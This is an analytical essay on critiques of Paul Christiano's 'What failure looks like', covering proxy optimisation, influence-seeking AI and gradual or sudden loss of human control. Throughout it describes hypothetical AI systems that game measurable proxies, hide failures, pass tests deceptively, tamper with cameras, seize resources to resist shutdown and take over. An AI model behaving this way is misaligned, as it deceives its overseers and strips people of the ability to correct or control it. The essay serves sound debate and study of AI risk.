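# The vagueness objection to stories of gradual loss of control to AI

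## The 2019 story and the terms needed to discuss it

The vagueness objection is a criticism of stories of AI catastrophe in which people lose control of the world gradually, without a machine suddenly seizing power. Critics complain that the people who tell these stories don't say who deploys which AI system, which decisions go wrong, or how the errors go uncorrected.

The main target of the vagueness objection is a short blog post, Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano was then an AI safety researcher at OpenAI, and he published the post on LessWrong, an online forum where people worried about AI risk debate it. The AI researcher Richard Ngo went back to the post looking for examples to quote and wrote in the comments that it was "all very vague". The objection is also relevant to the later thesis of gradual disempowerment, which holds that people lose influence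 as institutions stop needing their participation.

Christiano tells the story in two parts. In Part I, AI systems pursue measurable stand-ins for what people care about, and people slowly lose control over society's direction. In Part II, some systems pursue influence for themselves, and the gradual loss of control can end in a sudden collapse. Both parts start from how engineers build modern AI.

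### Training, proxies and intent alignment

Engineers usually train such a system on the results of its actions instead of writing out its behaviour rule by rule. Christiano (2023) describes this process in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to other researchers. A large neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, proposes an action. Someone carries it out, measures the result, and judges how good it looks; this judgement is the reward. The training process then adjusts the network so that it tends to propose actions with higher rewards, and the cycle repeats. Nobody has to understand why a given action works. Christiano expects people to rely more on this kind of training as they use AI in fields they understand less, because when nobody can follow the reasoning, they can only judge the results.

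Training by results requires a result that someone can measure, but people often can't measure what they care about, so they use a proxy. A proxy is a measurable quantity that a person or a machine pursues in place of the real goal. For example, a police force that wants less crime can count reported crimes. The count falls when there is less crime, but also when victims stop reporting it. *What failure looks like* gives several examples of proxies and the goals they replace: reported life satisfaction instead of a good life, wealth on paper instead of effective control over resources, and persuading someone instead of helping that person find out what is true.

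The other term is intent alignment. Christiano defined it in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), which calls an AI aligned with its operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". The definition concerns the AI's motives, not its competence. An assistant who buys you apples because they believe you like them is aligned with you even if you prefer oranges. It matters more for the 2019 story that a misaligned system can be very useful. In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast about AI risk, Christiano compared such a system to an employee who doesn't care about your welfare but cares a great deal about performance reviews. That employee will do a lot of good work for you if you review the work sensibly.

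Christiano himself called the definition "extremely imprecise". It is unclear what "trying" or "motive" means for an AI system, and he thought it was a mistake to infer a system's motives from the objective engineers trained it on. He pointed out that evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, but humans do not try to maximize it. Part II depends on this difference between what a process selects for and what the selected organism or system pursues.

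### Part I: measurable goals win

*What failure looks like* begins by comparing two tasks. The first is persuading Bob to vote for Alice. You can try many approaches and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob and search it for the right approach. The second is helping Bob figure out whether a vote for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Trial and error doesn't work here because you can't quickly measure whether you have succeeded, so you have to understand what you are doing. The rest of Part I is an argument about what happens as the first kind of task becomes much easier and the second does not.

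People already find measurable goals easier to pursue than goals that are hard to measure, and institutions favour them. Machine learning widens this gap because a computer can test a huge number of strategies against a measure. At present, Christiano writes, people steer society partly by thinking and talking about the future they want. As reasoning developed through trial and error gets stronger, their reasoning has less influence. Eventually, society's course is determined by "powerful optimization with easily-measurable goals rather than by human intentions".

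People will try to harness this power by building proxies for what they value. Christiano gives four cases in which the proxy and the value come apart:

| Who relies on the proxy | What the proxy tracks | What eventually improves it |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | Profit | Manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extortion, theft |
| Investors | The sense that their money is having an effect | Advisers who manipulate them into believing so |
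| Law enforcement | Complaints and the public's reported sense of security | Concealing failures, suppressing complaints, coercing citizens |
| Legislators | The appearance of dealing with real problems | Weakening people's ability to perceive problems, and telling more convincing stories about where the world is going |

The law enforcement case comes closest to a worked example. In it, a police force at first reduces complaints and makes people feel safer, but eventually it does so by "creating a false sense of security, hiding information about law enforcement failures" and by worse means.

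In Christiano's story, people respond for a while by noticing the problems, improving the proxies and adding ad hoc restrictions against manipulation. Then the system grows too complex for anyone to work out the repairs by reasoning, so the repairs also depend on trial and error, again directed at something easy to measure, perhaps over a longer period. By the late stages, a large attempt at reform runs into "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals".

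In Christiano's story, there may never be "any discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails". Much of the public vaguely senses that something is wrong, and populist movements push for reforms that are mostly badly aimed. A few states may slow AI down considerably, but they fall behind economically and militarily. Educated people disagree, for understandable reasons. People are getting richer, and the forces taking control away from them resemble familiar problems, such as corporate lobbying or the difficulty of getting an agent to serve the person who hired it. People can disagree in good faith about whether the AI systems' purposes are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. In this ending, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", human values survive as one fairly weak force among many.

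### Part II: influence-seekers

Some things tend to expand their own influence. Christiano's examples are organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Influence-seeking is behaviour that gains or keeps power over events, whatever goal the power serves. Unless something checks them, things that behave this way come to dominate the systems they are part of, because they are the ones that spread.

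A policy is whatever inside an AI system determines how it acts. Training searches through an enormous number of policies and keeps those that score well. *What failure looks like* argues that once policies are sophisticated enough to understand the world, an influence-seeking policy will score well too, because doing well in training is a good way to get influence later. Four years later, a reader found this circular, and Christiano replied with the example of a capable policy that wants paperclips in the very long run. Such a policy can work out that performing well in training will help it get paperclips later, so it does, and training selects it without ever having to reward influence or paperclips directly.

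Christiano writes "I don't know" about how often this would happen, and gives considerations on each side. A wide variety of goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training modifies policies step by step, so a system might already be doing roughly the right thing before it is clever enough to benefit from seeking influence. If its understanding of the goal is still imperfect at that point, though, a slight increase in influence-seeking would improve its score just as well as a slightly better understanding would. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking appears by default. He thinks it possible, though less likely, that it appears almost always, even if people make a concerted effort to prevent it.

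Such policies would be hard to remove. If people give more influence to systems that seem nice and straightforward, seeming nice and straightforward becomes the best strategy for an influence-seeker. Efforts to suppress influence-seekers, which Christiano calls immune systems, work only while whoever runs them understands more than the influence-seekers do. When AI systems reason better than people, people must automate the immune systems too, which then come under the same pressure. He adds that this doesn't depend on a particular training method. The trial and error could also be engineers tinkering with an automated company.

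Early on, the influence-seekers are useful, earning money for their owners and giving sensible policy advice. Occasionally one fails badly. For example, an automated corporation steals the money it manages, or a law enforcement system starts seizing resources to resist being shut down. By then people broadly understand the danger, but they cannot tell how large it is, and countermeasures are expensive. If people are good at catching small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would frighten them into acting.

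The bad ending is a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail together. Eventually society depends on automation so heavily that people could not recover from one. The influence-seekers then have less reason to behave well, since they can expect to hold power after the collapse. Christiano thinks the trigger would probably be a period of strain, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. He describes how the failure begins in a passage Ngo later picked out: "A few automated systems go off the rails in response to some local shock." Their failure enlarges the shock, and other systems begin to fail because they face conditions unlike those they trained on. Frightened people make matters worse. Christiano calls this "going out with a bang". An ordinary industrial or financial disaster can look much the same while it is happening, but he thinks this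 one would leave behind powerful influence-seeking systems that people probably could not get rid of.

The story also has a quiet version, in which armies and bureaucracies automate and their leaders may find one day that they hold office but control nothing. A general gives an order and nothing happens, and his attempt to deal with that fails for the same reason. In the 2021 interview with Filan, Christiano described a civilian case, in which a man who is very rich on paper keeps giving instructions to subordinates and can never find out why nothing comes of them.

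Near the end of Part II, Christiano writes, "Any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely." Later defenders and critics both focus on this sentence. Christiano bases his worry on a general condition rather than a specific scenario. He argues that things will probably go badly if machine learning keeps producing influence-seekers and people cannot select against them.

The two parts overlap, since Christiano sees no clear line between a proxy that has broken down completely and a system that was never pursuing the proxy. In a later remark, which a reader copied into the comments, he wrote that he counts the catastrophic versions of Part I as a kind of misaligned power-seeking, and that power-seeking is the main way the problem gets locked in. A situation is locked in when the people living in it can no longer reverse it.

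### What Christiano was and was not claiming

*What failure looks like* describes the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment", a condition that is easy to miss. Wei Dai, a regular writer on the forum, missed it at first and replied with a list of other AI catastrophes that the story seemed to leave out. Christiano answered that some of these, such as propaganda so effective that it drives everyone insane, were different problems, and that others were aggravating factors that did not change the broad outline.

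In the same discussion, he also said his median expectation was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. Five months later, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he put the expected damage from failed alignment at about 10% of the value of the future, and added that he had made the number up. He saw several ways things could go right: the problem might turn out not to exist, ordinary effort might solve it, or people might choose not to build systems that would ruin them.

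Christiano wanted to show what failure looks like under something close to business as usual. People who heard warnings about AI often objected to an assumption in the warning, for instance that one system would leap to overwhelming superiority within days or weeks (a "fast takeoff"), that there would be a war, or that those in charge would be "asleep at the wheel". He set these assumptions aside so that readers could separate doubts about such aggravating factors from doubts about whether there was any risk at all. The people in his story take precautions, but these prove insufficient.

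Two misreadings came up quickly. The researcher Carl Shulman warned that the wording led readers to picture a world without armed machines, citing a Vox article that had taken "influence" to mean social persuasion. Christiano agreed that the article had misread it. He regarded control of the military as a central example of influence, and robot armies as an important aspect of Part II. He also conceded that Part I could mislead readers about pace. "Gradual" in this story describes the absence of a decisive moment better than it describes a length of time. The slow slide was the period in which people could still have done something, and to an onlooker it might be short, perhaps about a year before an outright takeover.

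Christiano's expectations have since moved towards the faster course he set aside in 2019. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) fears that AI systems will soon take over AI research and improve very rapidly, and he estimates the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over one year and 15% over three. Two months later, in an interview published as Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he said the one-year risk was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". In lectures in Toronto that same month, reported in Wells (2026), *Driverless*, he called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development goes on at full speed. These figures are not comparable with the 10% from 2019, which measured lost value over the whole future. His account of training has changed much less, and his 2026 statement still traces the danger to companies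 that train AI agents to get as much reward as they can. He had already written in the 2019 post that a faster takeoff makes broad deployment less likely, and that the same basic problems then arise inside an AI laboratory.

### The three questions

The objection comes down to three questions: who deploys which system, which decisions go wrong, and how the errors go uncorrected. Christiano partly answers each one.

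When *What failure looks like* discusses deployment, it names kinds of institution: companies, investors' advisers, police forces, legislatures and armies. It doesn't name a particular firm or agency, or describe a product that one of them buys and uses. The 2023 talk gives more detail, describing AI systems that run warehouses and data centres, write most code, handle litigation, make most trades and would fight a war, but it too refers only to sectors.

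Part I describes types of conduct, such as a police force suppressing complaints, but no occasion when an official mistakenly approves a particular policy. Part II comes closer to describing single events, with a corporation that absconds and an order that soldiers or machines ignore. Christiano describes the crash itself only in terms of "some local shock" and systems that start failing, without specifying what those systems were doing beforehand.

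He answers the question about correction in the most detail. Repairs work at first, but they become too complex for people to understand and are left to automated systems with their own measurable goals. States that slow down fall behind those that don't. Influence-seekers learn to pass the tests, and early success in catching small failures removes the warnings that might have prompted larger reforms. But he doesn't trace any single attempt at correction, by a court, a regulator or a company's board, to the step at which it fails.

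## What critics say the story leaves out

In about 2020, a year or so after Christiano published *What failure looks like*, Ngo commented that the post was vague. Ngo complained that one passage, in which automated systems go off the rails after a local shock, "doesn't constrain my expectations" about what those systems are doing. The passage also gives readers no way to tell a shock that society could recover from apart from one that it couldn't. It leaves open whether AI systems would have to control armies before a failure became permanent, or whether control of basic infrastructure would be enough. It also leaves open how well they would have to cooperate to keep people from targeting them one at a time. Ngo ended by "downgrading my credence in this scenario", which means considering it less likely to be true.

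Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that *What failure looks like* was "light on concrete details" but nominated it for the forum's review of posts from 2019. Shah found it "much more compelling" as a description of the future than the usual stories, which Shah thought mostly show what happens if people refuse to face the problem. This doesn't really answer Ngo, because a description can be better than its rivals and still deserve little confidence. When the post came out, Wei Dai had the opposite worry from Ngo's, that a vivid story about one risk would stick in readers' minds and make them forget the others.

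Some early readers could picture the story easily because it looked like the world they already lived in. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether *What failure looks like* described a future catastrophe or current events. Tobias Baumann, who studies the risk of large-scale future suffering, similarly argued that organizations already chase what they can measure and companies already seek influence, which societies usually manage to keep in check to some degree. He saw no clear reason why powerful AI should make these problems worse instead of better. He added that difficulty with hard-to-measure goals might be a weakness of current machine learning that a generally intelligent system would not share.

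Christiano replied to Baumann that machine learning largely consists of techniques of the form "try a bunch of things and do more of what works", which need results that someone can check. He agreed that AI in general doesn't have to work this way, and said he was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong. So Part I depends on a forecast about how engineers will build AI.

At the end of 2019 a pseudonymous forum user, Grue_Slinky, asked why the story singles out ease of measurement, when machine learning handles some tasks better than others for several reasons. A country's economic output is easy to measure, for example, but economists have at most a few hundred data points for it, far too few to train a deep neural network. Machine learning might therefore speed up microeconomics more than macroeconomics. Neural networks also seemed weak at learning cause and effect. Grue_Slinky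 suspected that someone could list things that might go wrong because of any of these weaknesses, much as Christiano did for measurement.

Shah replied that deep learning would probably overcome the other weaknesses in time. Shah also expected AI systems to learn to do what people mean, but thought they were more likely to fail at this than at the others. Shah's view is a reason to single out measurement, but it is a guess about which obstacle will last longest.

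Grue_Slinky also doubted that people would fail to notice the trouble. Grue_Slinky thought people usually try new methods on everything, quickly notice where they don't work, and stop using them there, and gave the mathematician George Dantzig as an example. In the late 1940s Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical method for solving linear optimization problems. He later used it to plan his own diet and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer recommended. It recommended 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he gave up and ate a common-sense diet.

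Another commenter pointed out that Dantzig's computer only gave advice, which he could ignore. The systems in Part I act in the world, and their mistakes are harder to spot than a diet that includes a bathtub of vinegar. Shah added that Part I describes a world where AI is responsible for a very large part of the economy, perhaps more than 90%, which has no good historical precedent. These replies weaken the analogy, but they don't explain how a bad decision gets past the people who would object to it.

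### Four faults that people call vagueness

Critics who call the story vague are complaining about several different things, and each needs its own repair.

A statement is ambiguous if it has more than one meaning and readers can't tell which one the writer intends. For example, "influence" in Part II of *What failure looks like* can mean either the ability to persuade people or power over events, including military power. A writer can fix an ambiguity by choosing another word.

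Generality is different from vagueness, because a general statement may have a single clear meaning that covers many kinds of case. Christiano's meaning is clear enough. His examples of influence-seekers run from organisms to corrupt bureaucrats, and he says his concern applies to reasoning inside one computer as well as to reasoning spread across a whole economy. Generality is often harmless, as in "smoking causes cancer", which covers many smokers and brands. But Christiano's description is broad enough to include growth-obsessed companies, so it also fits the present, which is why Mowshowitz and Baumann asked what AI would change.

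The passage that annoyed Ngo is underspecified because Christiano leaves out details that determine whether a claim is true or how to respond to it. If a failure becomes permanent only when AI systems control weapons, governments could prevent a permanent failure by keeping weapons in human hands. If control of the electricity grid is enough to make it permanent, that precaution would not be enough, and engineers would need to maintain manual controls. "Smoking causes cancer" is true whatever the brand, but whether the crash in Part II is permanent depends on the missing details.

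A writer can also leave out a causal step by not explaining how one event brings about a later one. In Part II, once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, the influence-seekers "stop behaving in the intended way", because they would now gain from the collapse. Ngo questioned this step in a 2019 comment on *What failure looks like*, arguing that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they have a reason to police each other. Ngo compared the situation to every world leader launching a coup at once. The world might not recover from that, but it is very unlikely unless the leaders can coordinate.

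Wei Dai tried to fill this gap by suggesting why influence-seekers might defect. They might expect people to organize and take back what they had lost, hope to seize human property in the confusion, or expect desperate people to give them more power in return for help. He also thought they could defect without much coordination, as many Chinese military commanders did when they became warlords in the same period. Ngo replied that coordination would be hard for systems about as powerful as companies and fairly easy for systems about as powerful as countries. A reader called niplav later pointed out that each system has an incentive to move before the others, and that early movers would alert people to the danger. These explanations involve different motives and different amounts of power, and Christiano hadn't chosen among them.

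In Part I, Christiano expects repairs to become too complicated for human reasoning. Shah thought it plausible that people would also use AI to improve their reasoning, so he expected the problem in Part I to be solved by default. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, found too little in Part I about how the situation becomes locked in and suggested several mechanisms.

### What readers took the story to mean

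The word "influence" in *What failure looks like* misled Dylan Matthews, whose Vox article Shulman quoted in the comments. Matthews explained that a startup has to influence investors and engineers, and that anyone who wants a new law has to influence members of Congress. He concluded that machine learning would produce programs "extremely good at influencing people". In his version, after society breaks down, persuasive machines keep giving advice that some people follow.

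Matthews deserves some of the blame for the misunderstanding. *What failure looks like* counts organisms among the influence-seekers and describes military leaders whose orders are ignored, and neither example has much to do with winning over investors. But Christiano admitted that the word "influence" "probably gives people the wrong idea" and said he should change it, though it is still in the post. He had preferred it to "power" because it was more specific and less likely to start an argument about what power is.

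Christiano had left other details open too, as the discussion of robot armies that followed shows. Shulman thought readers should understand that AI ends up controlling the means of coercive force, however it gets there. Christiano replied that people would fail well before machines could defeat a united humanity, since there are easier ways to fail than losing a clean war. He worried that stressing this point would make unity look like a solution when it would only buy time. But he thought stressing robot armies could mislead readers too, since people would be in trouble with or without a literal army. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, then asked why armies were important. She could imagine a takeover mostly by manipulation, with the physical elimination of humans as an afterthought. *What failure looks like* is compatible with both Kosoy's ending and Shulman's.

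Whether the AI systems in Part I of *What failure looks like* are violent depends on points that Christiano made only in the comments, in an exchange with Shulman. Christiano said that he didn't expect robot armies to be a short-term concern, and that developers could probably stop AI systems from killing people by training them to take actions whose predicted results look acceptable to people on video. Shulman reminded him that he had written about AI systems that tamper with the cameras. Christiano answered that most plausible ways of tampering would pass through stages that a weaker AI could detect, so developers would probably prevent it for a long time, though he thought this protection would eventually fail. He also conceded "a miscommunication about the end state" and said that the post's phrase "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement.

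Shah's experience with specialists is more troubling than a journalist's misreading, which proves little about a technical post. Shah pictured Part I, when it doesn't lead to Part II, as a world where everyone alive has a great life but people have little control over the future. Nearly all of the loss in this picture is in the distant future, in what humanity could have done with the rest of the universe. Shah once described this picture to about six people, all at least interested in AI safety, and none had the same impression. They pictured a world where life from moment to moment was worse than it is now, and they still found Part I convincing.

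Six people in one conversation is a small sample, and Shah was recalling it from memory. Still, his unpopular reading may have been closer to Christiano's. Another commenter found a remark in which Christiano said that AI would probably still increase people's absolute wealth, and that the problem was their shrinking share of influence over the future. The difference matters because people may notice and resist if daily life gets worse, and researchers can look for falling welfare as a sign of trouble. Neither is likely to help if everyone is comfortable.

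Ben Pace, who works on LessWrong, condensed the post and its comments in July 2020 and chose the grim reading. In his version of Part I, official statistics improve while crime continues and people live miserably. He called Part II failure "by enemy action", and several readers objected that this sounded like malicious humans misusing AI. Pace had warned that most of his errors were probably where he tried to be more concrete than the original. Some readers also took the systems in Part I to be narrow tools without goals of their own, and Ngo and Christiano returned to that question when they argued about the story in 2021. Clarke later looked for a very short, clear summary of the post to send to people, couldn't find one, and tried to write one.

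### Vague claims and untestable claims

Many vague claims can still be tested, because a claim is unfalsifiable only if no observation could count against it. Christiano's *What failure looks like*, for example, predicts that law enforcement will reduce complaints and make people feel safer while concealing its failures. It gives no date, country or type of AI system, but researchers could compare official complaint figures with independent surveys of crime victims, both where the police rely heavily on AI and where they don't. If the two measures kept agreeing as the police came to depend on AI, that would be evidence against the prediction.

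Grue_Slinky thought Part I was testable and that the evidence so far counted against it. Companies had already deployed a lot of machine learning by the end of the 2010s, and Grue_Slinky saw no particular sign of the predicted trouble. Shah replied that AI still had very little effect on the economy, and that concerns about its fairness were already some evidence for Part I, because nobody can measure whether a classifier (a program that sorts people or things into categories) is fair. Another commenter cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that social media algorithms get more clicks by making their users more predictable, and that political extremists are very predictable. The commenter added that Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, said Facebook had since changed this.

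These people disagree about what the evidence shows, which suggests that some evidence is relevant. But they have not agreed on the point at which the trouble should have appeared. Shah's figure of 90% of the economy would provide one, but it would be a bad point for a test because by then people might no longer be able to act on the result.

A precise story can be harder to test than a vague one. Christiano could have named an electricity company, the AI system that runs its grid, and the date on which the system will turn against its owners, and added that the system will behave perfectly until then. That story would be precise, but before that date the company couldn't tell from the system's behaviour whether the story was true, because a loyal system would behave the same way. Part II of *What failure looks like* already has this difficulty, because influence-seekers pass whatever tests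 people set. More names and dates wouldn't help. Researchers would need evidence other than the system's behaviour, for example from inside the system.

### The objection as an argument

Ngo drew a conclusion about how likely the story is. Other people care more about whether it tells them what to do. Both conclusions start from the same complaint, but they need different premises to support them. The argument about credence goes like this:

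1. Christiano does not say who deploys which system, which decisions go wrong, or how the errors escape correction.
2. Whether people lose control for good depends on those details.
3. Readers have no good reason, from the post or from anywhere else, to expect the details to turn out badly.
4. Readers who found the story convincing assumed that they would.
5. So those readers should give the story less credence.

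The argument about guidance also begins with premise 1, and then continues:

6. To prevent a harm, people need to know where they could interrupt it.
7. Where they could interrupt this one depends on the missing details, and no measure would work whichever way the details turned out.
8. The people planning the work can't fill in the details themselves.
9. So the story cannot guide their work.

Premise 1 is slightly too strong, because Christiano does name kinds of institution and says a fair amount about why repairs fail. A critic can weaken it to say that his answers don't identify any particular system, decision or attempted correction, and both arguments still work.

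Premise 1 alone doesn't support either conclusion, because leaving out details usually makes a claim more probable. "Some automated systems fail in a crisis" is at least as likely as "the trading systems of three large banks fail in a crisis", since the first is true whenever the second is. Anyone who argues that the story deserves less credence has to show that some step in it lacks support. Premises 2 and 3 are meant to show this.

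Suppose, for illustration, that a reader gives a large correlated failure of automated systems a 50% chance. The probability of the whole story is that figure multiplied by the chance that people would never regain control after such a failure. The result is 45% if that chance is 90%, but only 5% if it is 10%. The answers to Ngo's questions, such as who controls the armies and how well the AI systems cooperate, could move a reader from one result to the other. A reader who doesn't know the answers should settle on a probability between the two rather than conclude that it is zero.

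This also explains why rereading the post gave Ngo good reason to become less confident. Ngo had remembered examples that weren't there, and so had been relying on support the post didn't provide (premise 4). Someone who had noticed on a first reading that the examples were missing, and had allowed for that, would have nothing to correct.

Christiano's best reply is to deny premise 3. He thinks that if machine learning routinely produces influence-seekers and people can't select against them, things will probably go badly whatever the details. If he is right, readers have a reason to expect a bad outcome even if they don't know which system will fail first. The gap Ngo found in 2019 counts against this reply, because influence-seekers with a lot to lose might restrain each other.

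None of this settles whether the story can guide anyone's work. An engineer can read a very improbable story about hackers shutting down a particular city's water pumps and still find a weakness worth fixing. Conversely, a doctor may be certain that a patient has a bacterial infection but not know which bacterium is responsible, so she can't choose a drug that works against only one kind. But she may have an antibiotic that works against most of them, in which case her ignorance does the patient little harm. The argument about guidance therefore needs the second half of premise 7, which rules out any measure that would work regardless of the details.

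The case for premise 7 depends on who is asking. An official deciding which systems must stay under human control needs answers to Ngo's questions, because an answer about armies would lead to different rules than an answer about power stations. A researcher trying to keep influence-seeking out of AI systems during training can start without those answers. Shah called Part II of *What failure looks like* a good abstract description of the kind of scenario Shah was personally trying to avert.

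## How errors could escape correction

Christiano's story depends more on the third question, how the errors go uncorrected, than on the other two, because people often fix bad situations, and one they fix isn't the catastrophe he describes. Grue_Slinky's example of George Dantzig's diet is the simplest case for expecting correction. Dantzig could see at once that the vinegar was a mistake, and he could ignore it because his program only gave advice.

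Systems that act can fail in obvious ways too. In a comment on *What failure looks like*, Donald Hobson imagined an AI system that runs a city's traffic lights and learns to send drivers round in circles, because a moving car doesn't count as part of a traffic jam. Another system, told to lower the crime rate, makes the crime report forms longer. Hobson expected people to notice such tricks quickly. A system that learns by trial and error has to try a bad method before it can learn to avoid it, so he thought it would probably cause several public outcries, and that mistrust would slow the deployment of similar systems. But he also thought that after many rounds of patching, the crime system might find a method people wouldn't notice. This could happen because each patch removes only a trick that people have noticed.

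### Whether people would notice

In 2021 Ngo published a longer criticism of Part I, and Christiano replied in the comments. Ngo expected any new technology to do more good than harm in most cases, and expected people to usually stop the uses that harm them. Ngo admitted that the second expectation is less reliable, but argued that a slow catastrophe should meet more opposition than any earlier harm because it would be worse. Ngo thought it would take exceptional evidence to overturn both expectations, and could find only half a blog post by Christiano and a follow-up by Clarke.

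Ngo also doubted that a system trained on a simple measure could do what Part I describes. A police force's AI could hide the force's failures only by keeping surveys and studies from revealing them. An AI that deliberately planned this and overcame the people who objected would be a general, misaligned agent, which is a more familiar worry. If systems were that general, Ngo thought, developers should be able to train them to pursue vague goals, much as people can follow vague instructions.

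Christiano replied that the systems in Part I understand the world well and that he had never meant narrow tools. People are the ones who work by trial and error, because they don't understand the systems and have to choose between them by their results. Ngo accepted this and acknowledged in a note added to the criticism that it had misread Christiano.

Training a system takes so many measurements that each one has to be cheap. Developers can use much more expensive ones when they decide whether to deploy or withdraw it. Ngo expected thousands of academics to spend years studying the effects of the most powerful systems. On this argument, a system that has learned to look good on the cheap measurements has had no practice at fooling the expensive ones, so the expensive ones should expose it.

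Christiano expected a smaller gap between cheap and expensive checks, because developers want systems that pass the expensive ones and will find ways to train for those as well. He thought they could realistically collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans. If training can already take a system from tasks that last a second to tasks that last a month, he argued, extending it to two years is a fairly small step. He also thought that the cheap and expensive measurements are basically the same kind of thing. For example, a longer study of how satisfied people are with the police still measures satisfaction. In his view, what people really want is something else, which they can't define cleanly.

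Ngo answered that trial and error over years is too slow to shape a system much. If a system does well for years on checks it never trained on, either its designers gave it good motives or it is deceiving people on purpose. Ngo found it hard to picture a system that deceived people so thoroughly but didn't also decide to take over.

Christiano said he often argued that if people really try, they have at least a 25% or 50% chance of getting a system that carries its good behaviour over to new situations as intended. He was equally willing to argue that the chance is at most 50% or 75%. He also thought people couldn't find out by testing which training methods work, because systems with either kind of bad motive would behave well for a long time. This is a problem for anyone who relies on Dantzig's example, in which the error, a bathtub of vinegar, was easy to spot.

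### Whether people could replace the bad systems

Ngo asked why people who noticed the errors couldn't keep working on alignment and replace the bad systems with better ones, and suggested that the systems might stop them.

Christiano answered that people might keep working on the problem and keep failing, because it is very hard or because they don't make an excellent effort. He thought that even a billion dollars a year might produce "a catastrophic mess of people working on irrelevant stuff". He said the most important reason was that change would accelerate radically. People might not invest heavily in the problem until five or ten years before a singularity, meaning explosive growth too fast for people to follow. After that, they might try to replace the AI systems and fail, or they might see nothing wrong because they could no longer perceive or affect what was happening in most of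 the world.

Failed research explains why an error lasts for a while, but later researchers might succeed. With acceleration, they might be too late if something irreversible happens first. Only the last answer, in which people can't remove the systems or see no reason to, explains why the loss of control would be permanent.

Christiano also admitted a mistake in this exchange. He had ended Part I before the explosion of growth because he thought that people would have made all the important decisions by then. He said that what came afterwards still mattered for understanding the story, and that the story would justifiably sound very different to someone who didn't expect such rapid growth. Ngo hadn't realized that the story stopped there, and found it more sensible as an account of the period before the explosion. This is a significant concession to the vagueness objection, because Christiano's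 answer to the third question depended on an assumption about speed that he hadn't spelled out.

He made a second concession when he later said that misaligned power-seeking is the main way Part I gets locked in. He was replying to a commenter who argued that Part I threatens humanity's future only if the AI systems seek power. Defenders of Part I had compared AI to fossil fuels and social media, which people find very hard to give up even when they know the harm. The commenter answered that this explains why people would be stuck with AI, but not why the AI would stay bad. People would struggle to ban social media, but they can improve it. For example, YouTube's recommendation system at first maximized clicks, and the company later changed it to learn from human feedback.

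Christiano largely agreed. He said that without power-seeking, people might still fail to use AI to improve things like government, because it is hard to pursue goals that they can't measure quickly. He called this a missed opportunity and compared it to the failures of the education system.

So Part I is not a separate story of catastrophe, but it does describe a separate source of the motive to resist correction. A police system whose only goal is to raise the public's reported sense of security has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if it did not want power from the start, because the figure would fall if they did. Evidence that AI systems pursue proxies supports only the beginning of Part I. For example, a gap between reported and actual crime would be evidence that the police system is pursuing the wrong goal. Supporting the ending would also require evidence that such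 systems resist replacement.

### Whether partial control can last

Part I describes a long middle period in which people have lost some but not all control. Carl Shulman doubted that it would last. He argued that if people have fairly well-aligned AI, they will immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse most of the damage, such as the manipulation that comes from maximizing clicks on Facebook. If they can no longer reverse the damage, he argued, they will go on to lose nearly everything. He could imagine one stable mixture, a patchwork of states in which AI systems have taken over the United States and China while Japan's AI systems and robot army remain under human control.

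A commenter called SoerenMind agreed that the outcome would be one extreme or the other, but doubted that people would reach the good one so easily. A somewhat aligned system might aim at the wrong thing when people asked it to solve alignment. The plan would work if people could check the system's solutions, but then they could probably supervise AI without much trouble anyway. Christiano's own view in 2021 was closer to Shulman's than one might expect. He was fairly hopeful about a series of small steps, with each system only moderately smarter than the last and helping to train the next.

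If Shulman is right, the gradual decline in Part I is misleading about where the danger lies. The danger depends on whether people can still build and install better systems when they decide to, and a society that has lost much of its control may still be able to. A writer answering the third question would have to explain when and why people lose that ability.

Another hope is Ngo's suggestion that the most influential systems would police one another. Wei Dai replied that defection doesn't need much coordination, as the commanders who became Chinese warlords showed. He thought that today's leaders, especially in rich democracies, don't launch coups because they would have nothing to gain. He then asked Ngo whether influence-seekers wouldn't eventually defect. The main alternative he saw was that they would keep the peace because they expected to end up with most of the universe anyway,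 which he thought would be almost as bad.

Ngo answered that the doubt was mostly about "whether things will turn out badly this way", and said this depended on factors including whether attack is easier than defence, what share of powerful systems are mostly aligned, how willing influence-seekers are to gamble, and what rules they set up among themselves. Nobody in the exchange tried to work out these details. But Wei Dai's alternative shows that mutual policing may not help people much, because systems that prevent a crash by restraining one another could still keep people out of power. People would benefit only if some of the systems doing the policing were on their side.

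### Clarke's five mechanisms

Sam Clarke made the most direct attempt to answer the third question for Part I. Clarke proposed five mechanisms that could lock the situation in and looked for historical examples of each.

| Mechanism | How it keeps the error in place | Historical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term incentives | Organizations that give up AI fall behind those that keep it | Climate change, farming, New Zealand |
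| Regulatory capture | People who profit from the systems lobby against restrictions | Climate change |
| Genuine ambiguity | People are getting richer and disagree about whether anything is wrong | Climate change, New Zealand |
| Dependency and deskilling | Society can't run without the systems, and people have lost the skills to replace them | Farming |
| Opposition | The systems hide the problem or resist changes | New Zealand |

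To explain dependency, Clarke asks what would happen if researchers found that using electricity would eventually make humanity's future worse. People would look for ways to modify the grid, and some would try to discredit the research, but they almost certainly wouldn't give up electricity. If AI had replaced most doctors and lawyers, and most medical and law schools had closed to save money, giving up AI would be even harder.

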